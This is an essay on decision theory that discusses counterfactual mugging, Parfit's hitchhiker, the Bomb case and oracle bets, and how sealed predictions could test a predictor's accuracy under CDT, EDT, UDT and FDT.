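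Other commenters dispute whether paying now would help in later rounds. One argues that Omega does not look at your past choices, so you can refuse today and still pay next time. Another replies that whatever leads you to refuse today will probably lead you to refuse next time. Players have a reputation to protect if the Predictor judges people by their past behaviour, and they may think they have one if they don't know that it uses some other method.

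Announcing which round is last does not solve the problem. In that round, the player can gain nothing later by paying. A commenter points out that this also removes the reason to pay in the round before, since paying then will not fool Omega about what the player will do in the last round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Players who accept the argument never pay. If they ignore it until the end, only the last round resembles Nesov's offer. That round provides at most one answer per person, so the tester again needs many people.

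Another commenter describes a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 in every round. An onlooker sees a choice and a prediction each time, although the prediction is about the other side of the coin. If players treat heads and tails alike, which seems likely because the two requests mirror each other, the onlooker can score the Predictor without any sealed records. But a player who pays $100 in this game may still receive $10,000, so someone who pays here might well refuse Nesov's request, where paying cannot bring a reward.

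### Players that can be run twice

The missing answers are easy to obtain if the players are computer programs. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines players written as Python routines. Anyone with enough computing power could work out from the code what such a player would do. The commenter uses this example to argue that Newcomb-like problems can arise under ordinary physics. The example also suggests a better test.

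After a heads round, the witness restores the program to its state before the toss, tells it that the coin landed tails, and sees whether it pays. The witness can then check every recorded prediction against the program's choice and identify the wrong ones, so nobody has to infer the accuracy on heads from the accuracy on tails.

The second run must start from exactly the same state. If the program uses random numbers, the witness has to supply the same ones, and if it consults a clock or the internet, it must get the same information. Otherwise the program might pay in one run and refuse in another after receiving the same message, and a single rerun would not show what it would have done.

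Another commenter objects that predicting a program from its code would violate Rice's theorem, a computer science result that rules out any general method for deciding what arbitrary programs will do. A reply in the thread correctly points out that many particular programs can still be predicted. The witness can choose programs that are known to stop and give an answer, and a Predictor with the code and the starting state can run them. A perfect score would then be easy to achieve, so it would be poor evidence that anyone can predict people, whom no witness can restore to an earlier state.

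### Does sealing the prediction change Nesov's problem?

Nesov does not specify when Omega makes its prediction. It could wait until the coin has landed heads, then work out what you would have done. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the prediction as a reconstruction on demand, which might only require checking whether you follow a certain decision theory. If Omega works like this, it doesn't need to make a prediction when the coin lands tails, so there is no prediction to compare with your answer. The sealed version requires Omega to make a prediction in every round.

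If Omega is always right, this extra work does not affect the payoffs. Omega's early prediction matches the one it would have made later, so the expected gain from paying is still $4,950. The order of events can affect which choice is best under some decision theories, but not whether the prediction is correct.

A fallible Predictor may predict differently early than late. After the record is sealed but before the toss, a player might lose their job or read an essay on decision theory. A Predictor that waits can take this into account, so the test may understate the Predictor's accuracy in Nesov's original game. The test may also overstate it, because a Predictor that waits until the coin has landed heads knows that predicting "will pay" will cost it $10,000, and this could bias its judgement.

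The Predictor's promise also has to change. Nesov's Omega can say that it would have given you $10,000 on heads if you are someone who pays on tails. A Predictor that is right 97 per cent of the time can honestly say only that it would have given you the money if it had predicted that you would pay.

The coin can be tossed before the prediction, as long as the Predictor commits itself without knowing the result. The witness could toss the coin and hide it, let the Predictor study the player until just before the assistant would make the request, and then collect the record. The Predictor could then take account of late changes in the player without learning whether it will have to pay. The commenter who lets Omega foresee the coin also lets it ask for your $100 now because a coin it will toss in a thousand years will land tails. A record sealed before that toss would be no use for the test,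 because Omega would already have known the result when it wrote the record.

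## What is a predictor right about when the predicted situation never arises?

In the test with sealed predictions, a coin flip determines which players have to answer Omega's request, but in some other problems the prediction itself determines who reaches the predicted situation. People who would prove the predictor wrong may then never reach it, and if the predictor is perfect, it is hard to say what was predicted about some of them.

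### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert with no cash. A driver stops who cares only about money and is very good at predicting what people will do. He will take you to town if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there, but he cannot make you pay once you arrive. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, by the forum writer Chris Leong, assigns a loss of 1,000,000 units of utility to staying in the desert and a loss of 50 to paying the driver.

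CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money once you are in town, because you are already safe. A driver who predicts well enough will therefore leave people who follow either theory in the desert. UDT recommends paying, and Leong reports a consensus on LessWrong that you should.

If the driver expects you to pay, he takes you to town and everyone can see whether he was right. If he expects you to refuse, he drives away and nobody finds out. When the driver is fallible, we lack only evidence of whether he was right, but when he is perfect and rescues exactly the people who would pay, it is unclear what fact that evidence would establish.

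If a woman who never pays is in town, the driver must have predicted that she would pay, and because he is a perfect predictor, she does pay. This contradicts the assumption that she never pays. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so it follows both that she would refuse to pay in town and that she would pay. Any prediction the driver made about her would therefore count as correct.

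We could avoid the contradiction by counting only the people who reach town and calling the driver perfect if all of them pay, but then a driver who rescues nobody would also be perfect. Leong considers saying instead that the driver predicts whether the person could coherently be in town at all. He rejects this because he cannot see what about a hitchhiker would make her presence in town incoherent. She can hardly commit herself to refusing in a situation that cannot occur.

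### A driver who errs once in 10,000 cases

One repair is to let the driver make mistakes. In Leong's version, the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, he picks up whoever is there, and otherwise he predicts perfectly. Suppose he draws 120 and leaves the woman behind. We can now say without contradiction that if he had drawn a 1, she would have gone to town and refused to pay.

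Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses the same device. The paper reviews functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, and assumes that a predictor who had worked out that answer would have predicted differently too. In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer prefers victims he expects to pay. Schwarz specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT and would never pay might receive the demand.

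The drawback is that this is a different driver. Leong points out that people may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that makes very few mistakes. This driver also has more than one error rate. He is wrong about one refuser in 10,000 and never wrong about a payer, so if half of all hitchhikers would refuse, his overall error rate is 1 in 20,000. But he is wrong about every refuser who reaches town, because a refuser can only get there when the driver draws a 1.

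### Predicting a response to an input

Leong's preferred fix is to keep the driver a perfect predictor but change what he predicts. It separates the situation a person is in from the information she receives about it.

A function f takes a sequence of observations and returns a number that stands for a kind of situation: 1 for meeting the driver, 2 for arriving in town and 3 for still being in the desert afterwards. A decision rule d takes that number and returns an act. For the woman who never pays, d(2) is "don't pay". Her rule contains this entry even though she will never be in town, just as a calculator's program determines the answer to a sum that nobody will ever enter. If o stands for the observations of someone arriving in town, the driver predicts

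d(f(o)).

A driver who predicts perfectly rescues all and only the people who would respond to the information that they are in town by paying. The contradiction disappears because we no longer have to suppose that the woman is in town, only that she has a response to the information that she is. Leong concludes that it is meaningless to ask what someone would do in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask how they would respond to an impossible input. He later noticed that UDT already does something very similar, since it selects a map from inputs to acts. That map must specify an act even for observations the agent could never make.

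In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong reuses the repair for the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A perfect predictor cannot put a two-boxer in front of a full box, so he has it predict how the two-boxer would respond to an input that represents a full box.

A commenter on Leong's first post objects to the word "meaningless", arguing that if we can ask how someone responds to an impossible input that represents an impossible situation, we already have a way of reasoning about that situation. The commenter also denies that being in a situation shows that it is possible. If the driver imagines you in town, the imagined you will reason just as you would, and would be mistaken to conclude that the situation must be real. That mistake could matter because the driver acts on the result. Leong replies that he meant only that all impossible situations are logically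 equivalent, so an agent that responded to the situations themselves could have only one response to all of them. An agent can respond differently to different descriptions of impossible situations.

The same commenter thinks that perfect predictors are not a problem. We can replace the hitchhiker's decision with the same act wherever it occurs, both in town and in the driver's prediction. If the act is "pay", she is rescued and pays, and if it is "refuse", she dies in the desert. Leong agrees that this yields the right outcomes, but asks what fact about a real hitchhiker "refuse" would describe, since she never gets the chance to refuse. He answers that it would describe her response to the input.

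Schwarz has a related worry about FDT, which asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return. If anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, then on that supposition the opaque box in Newcomb's problem would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square. He suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead. Such agents could exist, so this is an ordinary possibility, and it is closer to something one can test.

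Leong's repair also suggests a test. If the hitchhiker is a program, a witness can feed it a false report that it has arrived in town and record its response. With a person, the witness would have to stage the arrival. But a refuser who firmly believes the driver is perfect has good reason to stop believing it when she finds herself in town, so her response shows how she treats a driver who seems to have made a mistake. Leong makes a similar point against a commenter, arguing that how people would treat a predictor they thought was imperfect might not represent how they would treat a perfect one. This seems to count against his own repair too, at least for people who follow the implications of what they see.

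Another commenter asks how anyone could know that a predictor was perfect. He calculates that it would take 6,932 correct predictions in a row to be sure of an error rate below 1 in 10,000. That standard is lenient, because a predictor with exactly that error rate would have an even chance of such a run. No finite record can rule out every error rate above zero. Leong accepts this and defends perfection as a useful abstraction.

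### What a perfect record in town can hide

Suppose a driver meets 1,000 hitchhikers, of whom 500 would pay. He takes 250 of them to town, and all 250 pay.

| | Taken to town | Left in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 250 | 250 |
| Would refuse | 0 | 500 |

His record in town is perfect, but he misjudged the other 250 payers and left them to die. He was therefore right about only 50 per cent of payers and 75 per cent of hitchhikers overall. The record in town shows only how accurate his "will pay" predictions were. His "will refuse" predictions were right 67 per cent of the time, but nobody in town can observe this.

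The driver's perfect record shows that he can recognise some payers, because if he had chosen 250 of these people at random, about 125 would have refused to pay. But an observer who sees only the people who reach town does not know that half of all hitchhikers would refuse. If everyone left behind would have paid, the perfect record took no skill, and the driver was right about only 250 of the 1,000. If they would all have refused, he was right about everybody. As far as the observer can tell, his overall accuracy could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent. A bank has a similar problem if it judges its lending decisions only by the loans it granted.

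A hitchhiker who intends to pay needs to know how accurately the driver predicts payers. If that accuracy is 50 per cent, half of these hitchhikers die, and their average loss is 500,025 units on Leong's figures, compared with 50 if the driver is always right. The driver's perfect record in town doesn't include these deaths, so it might wrongly suggest that honest hitchhikers are safe.

Leong introduced the random number to make the story coherent, but a similar device could also reveal these errors. Suppose the driver records his predictions and then takes to town a random tenth of the 750 people he expects to refuse, without telling them why. About 25 of these 75 people will pay, so a witness could infer that roughly a third of his "will refuse" predictions were wrong. At Leong's rate of 1 in 10,000, the driver would turn down about 10,000 people for every one he took, so the test would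 need a much higher rate.

### A bet on the Yankees or the Red Sox

So far, the hitchhiker has not known what the driver predicted. A different difficulty arises when a predictor announces its prediction and you can act on it. The standard example is a bet from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), which Joe Carlsmith later used in an essay on decision theory. The Yankees are about to play baseball against the Red Sox, whom they beat 90 per cent of the time.

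| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| You back the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Before you bet, an oracle that is never wrong tells you whether you will win. If it says you will win, a bet on the Yankees would pay $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If it says you will lose, a bet on the Yankees would lose $2 and a bet on the Red Sox only $1. The Red Sox bet looks better in both cases, so EDT recommends it whatever the oracle says, and you lose nine bets out of ten if you follow that recommendation.

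The next table shows how this happens, with 1,000 people backing each team.

| | Heard "you will win" | Heard "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees backers | 900 people, +$1 each | 100 people, −$2 each | +$0.70 |
| Red Sox backers | 100 people, +$2 each | 900 people, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

Red Sox backers do better than Yankees backers who heard the same announcement, but they do worse overall because most Red Sox backers heard "you will lose". Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

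Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend EDT by arguing that the overall averages cover the wrong population of acts. They also think the example is subtly incoherent. According to Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed would compare only people who have the same information when they choose, which here means people who heard the same announcement. Schwarz objects that this comparison takes EDT's way of evaluating choices for granted. He would compare people for whom all facts outside their control are the same, including which team will win, but he admits that he can't justify this from neutral premises either. The oracle's perfect record does not settle which reference class is right.

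Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that EDT goes wrong by applying the oracle's announcement to both bets, when it only has to be true of the bet you make. He supposes the oracle knows that the Yankees will win and that you will back them if you hear "you will win", so it can safely tell you that. The announcement doesn't mean you would also win by backing the Red Sox. If you would have responded by backing the Red Sox, the oracle would not have made it.

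What the oracle can truthfully say therefore depends on how you would respond.

| Your response | If the Yankees are going to win | If the Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees whatever you hear | "you will win" | "you will lose" |
| Back the Red Sox whatever you hear | "you will lose" | "you will win" |
| Yankees on "win", Red Sox on "lose" | either | neither |
| Red Sox on "win", Yankees on "lose" | neither | either |

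Leong describes the case at the bottom of the middle column. The Yankees are going to win, but you would bet on the Red Sox if the oracle said you would win your bet, and on the Yankees if it said you would lose. Either prediction would make itself false, so the oracle has to stay silent. An oracle that is never wrong therefore cannot always speak, and its record may be as selective as the driver's. With a person who responds this way, it can speak before only one game in ten, and it will be right every time it does.

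Two comments on Leong's post help show when an announcement holds whichever option you choose. In one, an oracle says that your taxi will arrive in one minute. You may as well get your coat, because the taxi's arrival doesn't depend on what you do. The other comment replaces the oracle with someone who promises to fix the game so that you win your bet. You would then win with either team, so you should back the Red Sox because they pay more. EDT's calculation is therefore correct for the fixer. But the fixer and the oracle could have been right equally often, so you can't tell from a record of correct announcements which of them you are dealing with.

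Carlsmith instead traces the problem to the announcement making your decision unstable. If you hear that you will lose, the Red Sox look better. But if you will back the Red Sox and lose, the Yankees will win, so you should back the Yankees instead. You would then win, which the oracle has ruled out. Schwarz finds a similar instability in his time traveller's bet, which pays $2 for heads and costs $1 for tails. If you decide to toss, you can expect to lose $1, since the time traveller has seen only tails. If you decide not to, his report does not cover your coin, and tossing it would have been worth 50 cents on average. Leong agrees that the instability is suspicious but is not sure that it is a mistake, since the oracle might know how often you will change your mind before you bet.

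Leong also thinks his reply weakens the usual case for two-boxing, which holds the prediction fixed while comparing the two choices. He allows that he may have shown only that a prediction can vary with the choice when the player hears it. A two-boxer can dispute even this. Suppose you hear "you will win", back the Yankees and win. Leong holds that if you had backed the Red Sox, the oracle would not have made that announcement. The two-boxer can answer that it would have, and would have been wrong. On either account the oracle is right about the bet you actually made, so we cannot tell from its record which account is correct.

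Nesov suggested in reply to Leong that a prediction must be true in the world where the oracle delivers it, even if that world isn't the actual one. He imagines an oracle that charges you 100 units after making its announcement. Your best plan is to be someone it can't make a correct announcement about, because then it can never charge you. As with the refuser in town, the outcome depends on how you would respond to something that doesn't happen.

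Nesov then proposed stipulating instead that the oracle's announcement is correct in every option you consider. His reason was that while you are still deciding, you don't know which option you will take, so you don't know where the oracle's guarantee ends. If you did know, you could deliberately choose an option outside it and prove the oracle wrong. He compared the stipulation to how we already treat several acts as possible when making a choice, although only one can happen if the world is deterministic. The stipulation causes no trouble in the end, since the announcement will be correct for whichever option you take. Leong said he would not strongly oppose this as a way of settling something the problem leaves vague.

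The proposal by itself doesn't determine which team to back, because the answer depends on whether you compare bets or policies. If you have heard "you will win" and your options are the two bets, stipulating that the announcement is correct for both gives $1 for the Yankees and $2 for the Red Sox. That favors the Red Sox, the same losing choice that EDT recommends. If your options are the policies of always backing one team, the oracle can be correct under both, and backing the Yankees is better by $1.40 a game.

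### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which you can see that one of your options would prove the predictor wrong. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs you $100. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing in it if she predicted Left. She told you in a note that she predicted Right. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from your choice.

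CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, on the grounds that if your decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would have chosen Left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill regards this as a decisive mistake. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the best outcome whenever you know for certain what each option will bring. You can see the bomb, so you know that Left will kill you and Right will cost you $100.

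The predictor's stated failure rate does not measure the chance that she is wrong about you once you have seen the bomb. The table below gives that chance, assuming her failure rate is the same for both kinds of person.

| | Before you see the boxes | After you see the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| You would take Left even with a bomb in it | 1 in 10^24 | certain |
| You would take Right | 1 in 10^24 | zero |

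Someone in the top row sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Similarly, Leong's driver was wrong about one refuser in 10,000 overall, but about every refuser who reached town.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* relies on the left-hand figure. People who would take Left almost never see a bomb, and in all but one of 10^24 cases they keep both their lives and their $100. The post quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who complains that MacAskill looks only at the one failure and ignores the cases in which FDT saves $100. Judged from before the prediction, the complaint is correct for anyone who values their life at less than $10^26. MacAskill's argument relies on the right-hand figure. If you see the bomb and are about to take Left, the failure has already happened, however rare it was, and taking Left will not put you among the people who found no bomb. Both sides can accept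 every number in the table but disagree about which column should guide the choice.

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated person saw, which affects what the predictor was right about. Someone who follows CDT or EDT would take Right on seeing a bomb and Left on seeing an empty box. If the simulation showed them a bomb, the predictor would predict Right and plant one. If it showed them an empty box, she would predict Left and leave it empty, and they would pay nothing. Either prediction would come true. So whether these people lose $100 depends on which input the predictor chose to simulate, which we can't infer from her accuracy.

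MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the predictor ran your decision procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in that country. This is a serious problem for FDT, which needs an account of what counts as the same algorithm. It is less serious for Leong's reading of a prediction, which only requires us to recognise which box a person takes when they see a bomb.

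Establishing the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 × 10^24 predictions without an error, or roughly 12 million years if eight billion people each played once a second. Even that record would mean little unless we knew who the players were. A commenter in the debate imagines people who always do whatever the predictor says they will do. Any predictor, including one that guesses at random, would have a perfect record with them.

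A small doubt about the predictor therefore makes a large difference. Suppose that, before looking, you thought there was one chance in a trillion that she was a fraud who planted a bomb and left the same note for everybody. If you are someone who would take Left, a genuine predictor would have given you a bomb with probability 1 in 10^24, while a fraud would have given you one for certain. Once you see the bomb, the odds are a trillion to one that she is a fraud. Someone who would take Right learns almost nothing from the bomb, because they expected to see it either way. UDT still recommends Left, because it judges the policy by the probabilities you held before looking, when the chance of a fraud was one in a trillion. If you value your life at $10 million, that risk costs a thousandth of a cent.

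## Should a well-tested predictor be paid?

In the Bomb case, both sides could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about what to do. The same disagreement can arise in the counterfactual mugging, even when the Predictor has passed a fair test. Suppose a sealed trial has found that the Predictor recognises 97 per cent of payers and 97 per cent of refusers. How much is it worth to be a payer? Is that value a reason to hand over $100 once the coin has landed tails?

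### What paying and refusing are worth

Let p be the chance that the Predictor writes "will pay" about someone who would pay, and q the chance that it writes "will pay" about someone who would refuse. A payer loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads with probability p. A refuser loses nothing on tails and receives $10,000 on heads with probability q. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

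paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 × p = $5,000p − $50

refusing: ½ × $10,000 × q = $5,000q.

Paying is better when p − q is greater than 0.01. If the Predictor is right about both groups with the same probability R, then p is R and q is 1 − R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.01, or R > 0.505. This threshold is slightly higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the sum at risk is a hundredth of the prize instead of a thousandth.

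| Accuracy for payers and for refusers | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 97% | $4,800 | $150 |
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 |

The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, that the Predictor can't foresee how it lands, that payments follow the record, that the two rates apply to you, and that every dollar matters equally. A biased coin changes the threshold. If it lands tails nine times in ten, payers lose their $100 more often and get fewer chances at the prize, so p − q must exceed 0.09 and R must exceed 54.5 per cent.

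An overall score of 97 per cent would not be enough to justify paying. The Predictor that reached that score by writing "will pay" for everybody makes refusing worth $50 more than paying. However, a Predictor that recognises every payer but only 70 per cent of refusers makes paying worth $4,950 and refusing $1,500. Sampling error matters much less. In the trial with 60 payers and 40 refusers, the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 89 per cent for payers and 87 per cent for refusers, and even at those rates paying is worth $4,400 and refusing $650.

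### Three moments at which you might decide

Suppose that during a sealed round someone explains the rules and offers you a binding contract to pay on tails. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that you will refuse to pay on tails if you don't sign.

If the offer comes before the Predictor studies you, signing affects what it finds, because it will be examining someone who is bound to pay. Assuming it is still right 97 per cent of the time, signing is worth $4,800 and declining is worth $150 under CDT, EDT and UDT, so signing is the better choice under all three.

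Once the record is in its envelope, signing can't change it. Let m be your probability that the record reads "will pay". Under CDT, signing is worth $5,000m − $50 and declining is worth $5,000m, so declining is $50 better whatever m is. If you are sure that you will decline, m should be 0.03, which makes signing worth $100 and declining worth $150. Under EDT, signing is evidence of what the Predictor wrote. The chance of a "will pay" record is 97 per cent if you sign and 3 per cent if you don't, so signing is again worth $4,800 and declining $150. This is Newcomb's problem with different sums, and EDT recommends signing for the same reason that it recommends one-boxing. UDT also recommends signing.

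EDT's figure holds only if the Predictor foresaw that somebody might offer you a contract. If the Predictor forecast only what you would do without a contract, and you know you would refuse, the record probably reads "will refuse" whether you sign or not. Signing is then no evidence about the record and costs $50 on average, so you should decline under EDT too.

After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An EDT agent may still take its own payment as strong evidence that the record reads "will pay", but the record has no effect on the payoff after tails, so CDT and EDT agents both refuse. A UDT agent compares the same two policies as before and pays.

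| When you decide | CDT: pay / refuse | EDT: pay / refuse | UDT: pay / refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Predictor studies you | $4,800 / $150 | $4,800 / $150 | $4,800 / $150 |
| Record sealed, coin not yet tossed | $5,000m − $50 / $5,000m | $4,800 / $150 | $4,800 / $150 |
| After tails | −$100 / $0 | −$100 / $0 | $4,800 / $150 |

The middle row exists only because the Predictor makes its prediction before the toss. If Omega instead waits until the coin lands heads and then works out what you would have done, a contract signed any time before the toss can affect its answer, so a CDT agent will sign it. Sealing the record early makes the Predictor's accuracy testable, but it also creates a period before the toss in which a CDT agent turns down a contract it would otherwise have accepted.

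The toss itself doesn't change the advice. If the witness tosses the coin first and hides the result, a CDT agent will still sign until the Predictor has written its record, and an EDT agent will still sign until it learns that the coin landed tails.

### Why should heads count once you have seen tails?

Nesov's player has no contract, because nobody mentions the game until the coin has landed. Chris Leong asked on LessWrong in December 2019 why you should care about an outcome that you know did not happen. He grants that a player who refuses to pay would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But he argues that someone who knows it landed tails loses nothing by this, so repeating the point doesn't answer his question.

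Saying that you should act as though you had committed yourself does little to justify paying after tails, because someone who acts like a committed payer only ends up $100 poorer. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a person who acts like a committed one-boxer usually finds the million, and so has reason to be glad to be that kind of person.

One reply is to judge decision rules in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a blackmailer who deploys a computer virus only against agents it expects to pay. Once the virus is deployed, a CDT agent pays, because refusing would be worse. But if the same agent were building a successor beforehand, it would build one that refuses, because the blackmailer would not deploy the virus against it. The paper concludes that a theory which finds the best policy and then follows it better captures what we mean by the best available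 action.

CDT would build a successor that acts differently from CDT itself, but this is not a contradiction. Building a successor affects the blackmailer's forecast, and paying after the virus is out does not, so we should expect a theory that judges acts by their effects to treat them differently. The blackmail example also makes a stronger case for choosing by policy than the mugging does. A refuser whom the blackmailer reads correctly benefits from being a refuser because they never see the virus, while a payer who has seen tails gets no such benefit, however well the Predictor has read them.

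MacDermott and colleagues make the disagreement more precise. To act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you have to make two changes to ordinary reasoning: evaluate the rule you follow instead of the single act, and stop conditioning on what you have observed. In the mugging, paying comes out ahead only if you make both changes. If you evaluate rules but take it as given that the coin landed tails, the rule "pay" is worth −$100 and the rule "refuse" is worth $0. If you ignore the result of the toss but evaluate only the act's effects, with the Predictor's forecast held fixed, paying loses $50 on average. With both changes, paying is worth $4,800 and refusing $150. Leong asks about the second change, and the formula doesn't justify it.

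Another reply is that agents learn that counterfactual muggings exist before they face one, by watching other people play or hearing reports they trust, so they can settle on a rule in advance. At that stage they don't know how their coin will land, and the best rule is to pay. Leong accepts that an agent can learn about the game this way, and he doesn't object to committing to pay in future muggings. His question is about a mugging that was already under way before the agent had considered the matter.

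Watching others would give you a good deal of evidence about the Predictor. The trial of 200 people illustrates what you could conclude from it. The tails group contained 60 payers and 40 refusers, and the Predictor was right about 58 of the payers and 39 of the refusers. If the heads group had matched it exactly, the average results would be as follows.

| | Everybody | Heads players | Tails players |
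|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$4,783 | +$9,667 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | +$125 | +$250 | $0 |

The Predictor's accuracy affects only the first two columns of the table. A trial of two million people would make those figures more exact but wouldn't change the −$100 and $0 in the third. Someone who has just seen tails can accept the whole table and still ask why they should consult the first column when they know they belong in the third. The Yankees bet raised the same dispute over reference classes, and a longer record doesn't resolve it in either case.

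Leong makes a related charge of circularity. People who say that paying does better on average are averaging over both heads and tails, but whether heads should count is the point at issue. The charge is fair, but it also applies to the other side, because anyone who looks only at the tails column has assumed that the other columns are irrelevant. The results of the trial can't justify either assumption.

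Raising the stakes shows how much the answer depends on that starting point. Leong replaces the $100 with your hand and the $10,000 with your life. If you value your life a hundred times as much as your hand, the ratio is unchanged and the threshold is still 50.5 per cent. Under UDT the decision is the same, although far fewer people would go through with it. Schwarz, reviewing functional decision theory, calls its advice "insane" in cases such as blackmail and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the theory recommends taking the smaller amount even though the agent can see what the boxes contain.

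Such reactions can't refute UDT on their own, since people also find it hard to keep promises that have become burdensome. *Embedded Agency* raises the possibility that humans already use something like UDT without noticing. Keeping a secret requires imagining how things would be if you had observed different facts, which the paper calls an "observation counterfactual". In its card game, Alice hides a low card because doing so helps her in the case where she draws a high one.

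But a promise is usually made to somebody, and people who keep a secret often expect to deal with the same people again. Nesov deliberately removed such reasons, and Alice lacks them too, because she plays only once. The Predictor's 97 per cent accuracy gives a person no reason to pay if they have seen tails, had never thought about the game before, and care only about the money they will actually have. A person who wants to follow whichever rule looked best beforehand does have a strong reason to pay, and can use the trial's result to work out how strong it is.

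### Being asked on both outcomes

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is the most direct attempt to answer Leong without assuming that heads matters. He and another forum writer, cousin_it, independently thought of this game, in which Omega asks for $100 on either outcome and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other. There are four policies. With a perfect Predictor, they yield:

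| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Comparing the first two rows requires no averaging over outcomes, because someone who always pays is $9,900 better off whether the coin lands heads or tails. At 97 per cent accuracy, someone who always pays gets $9,600 on average and someone who never pays gets $300. The break-even accuracy is again 50.5 per cent.

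If you would refuse on heads but pay on tails, you earn $10,000 when the coin lands heads and lose $100 when it lands tails. And if you refuse on heads simply because the coin has landed and the other outcome is unreal, you would have the same reason to refuse on tails. You would then always refuse and get nothing.

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaces the prize with a penalty. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks you for $1. After you answer, it opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would not have paid, it does you $1 million of damage. With these sums, paying is the better policy if Omega is right more than 50.00005 per cent of the time.

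A commenter there still refuses to pay. He argues that "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter", and that a person who does not exist can't get him into trouble. Another commenter replies that the prediction is a fact in the first commenter's actual world. His way of thinking led both to what Omega wrote and to his refusal, so he should expect the damage. The envelope makes this reply hard to resist, because the paper about the other outcome is on the table even though that outcome never happened.

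According to another comment, the new version is extortion and the old one is a bribe, and the difference matters if giving in encourages extortionists. Leong replies by stipulating that nobody will ever know, that the player can't discourage Omega, and that Omega will never do this again.

### Scoring the two-sided game

In both of Leong's versions, the only prediction concerns the outcome that did not occur. An onlooker can compare it with your actual answer only by assuming that you would give the same answer on heads and tails. A witness can avoid that assumption by asking for two sealed records before the toss, one for each outcome. After heads, your answer shows whether the heads record was correct, and the tails record determines whether you receive the money. After tails, the two records swap roles.

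Every round then produces a prediction that can be scored, whereas the one-sided mugging produces one only on tails. If 194 of 200 scored predictions are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 93.6 to 98.6 per cent. In the one-sided game, 200 rounds gave 100 scored predictions, and with 97 of them right the interval was wider, from 91.5 to 99 per cent.

Nobody can ever score the record that decides the payment, so the witness still has to infer its accuracy from the scored records, as in the one-sided test. The witness must also wait until the player has answered before opening the payment record.

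### Does the lesson carry over to the one-sided game?

Leong concludes from the two-sided game that considering only what is consistent with your observations can lead to a guaranteed loss. He quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks every argument for maximising expected utility assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. An agent that stops caring in this way and treats its two answers as unrelated will refuse on both outcomes, and will be poorer on both.

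The difficulty is that you can have a reason to pay in the two-sided game without caring about the other outcome. Suppose you have seen tails and expect that you would give the same answer on heads. Paying is then evidence that the predictor recorded "will pay" for heads, and that record determines whether you receive $10,000 on tails. EDT therefore recommends paying, since your expected payoff is $9,600 if you pay and $300 if you refuse. CDT recommends refusing because the record is already fixed. EDT and CDT thus disagree much as they do in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's reason for paying is money you would receive on tails, the outcome you have seen. In the one-sided game, you receive nothing on tails whatever the predictor recorded, so that reason no longer applies once you have seen tails.

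Leong conceded that paying in the two-sided game does not commit you to paying in the one-sided game. He also suggested making the two requests unequal, such as by asking for $200 on tails, so that you can't assume your answers would match. This weakens the evidence that one answer provides about the other, but EDT still pays the $200 if doing so raises the chance of a "will pay" record for heads by more than two percentage points.

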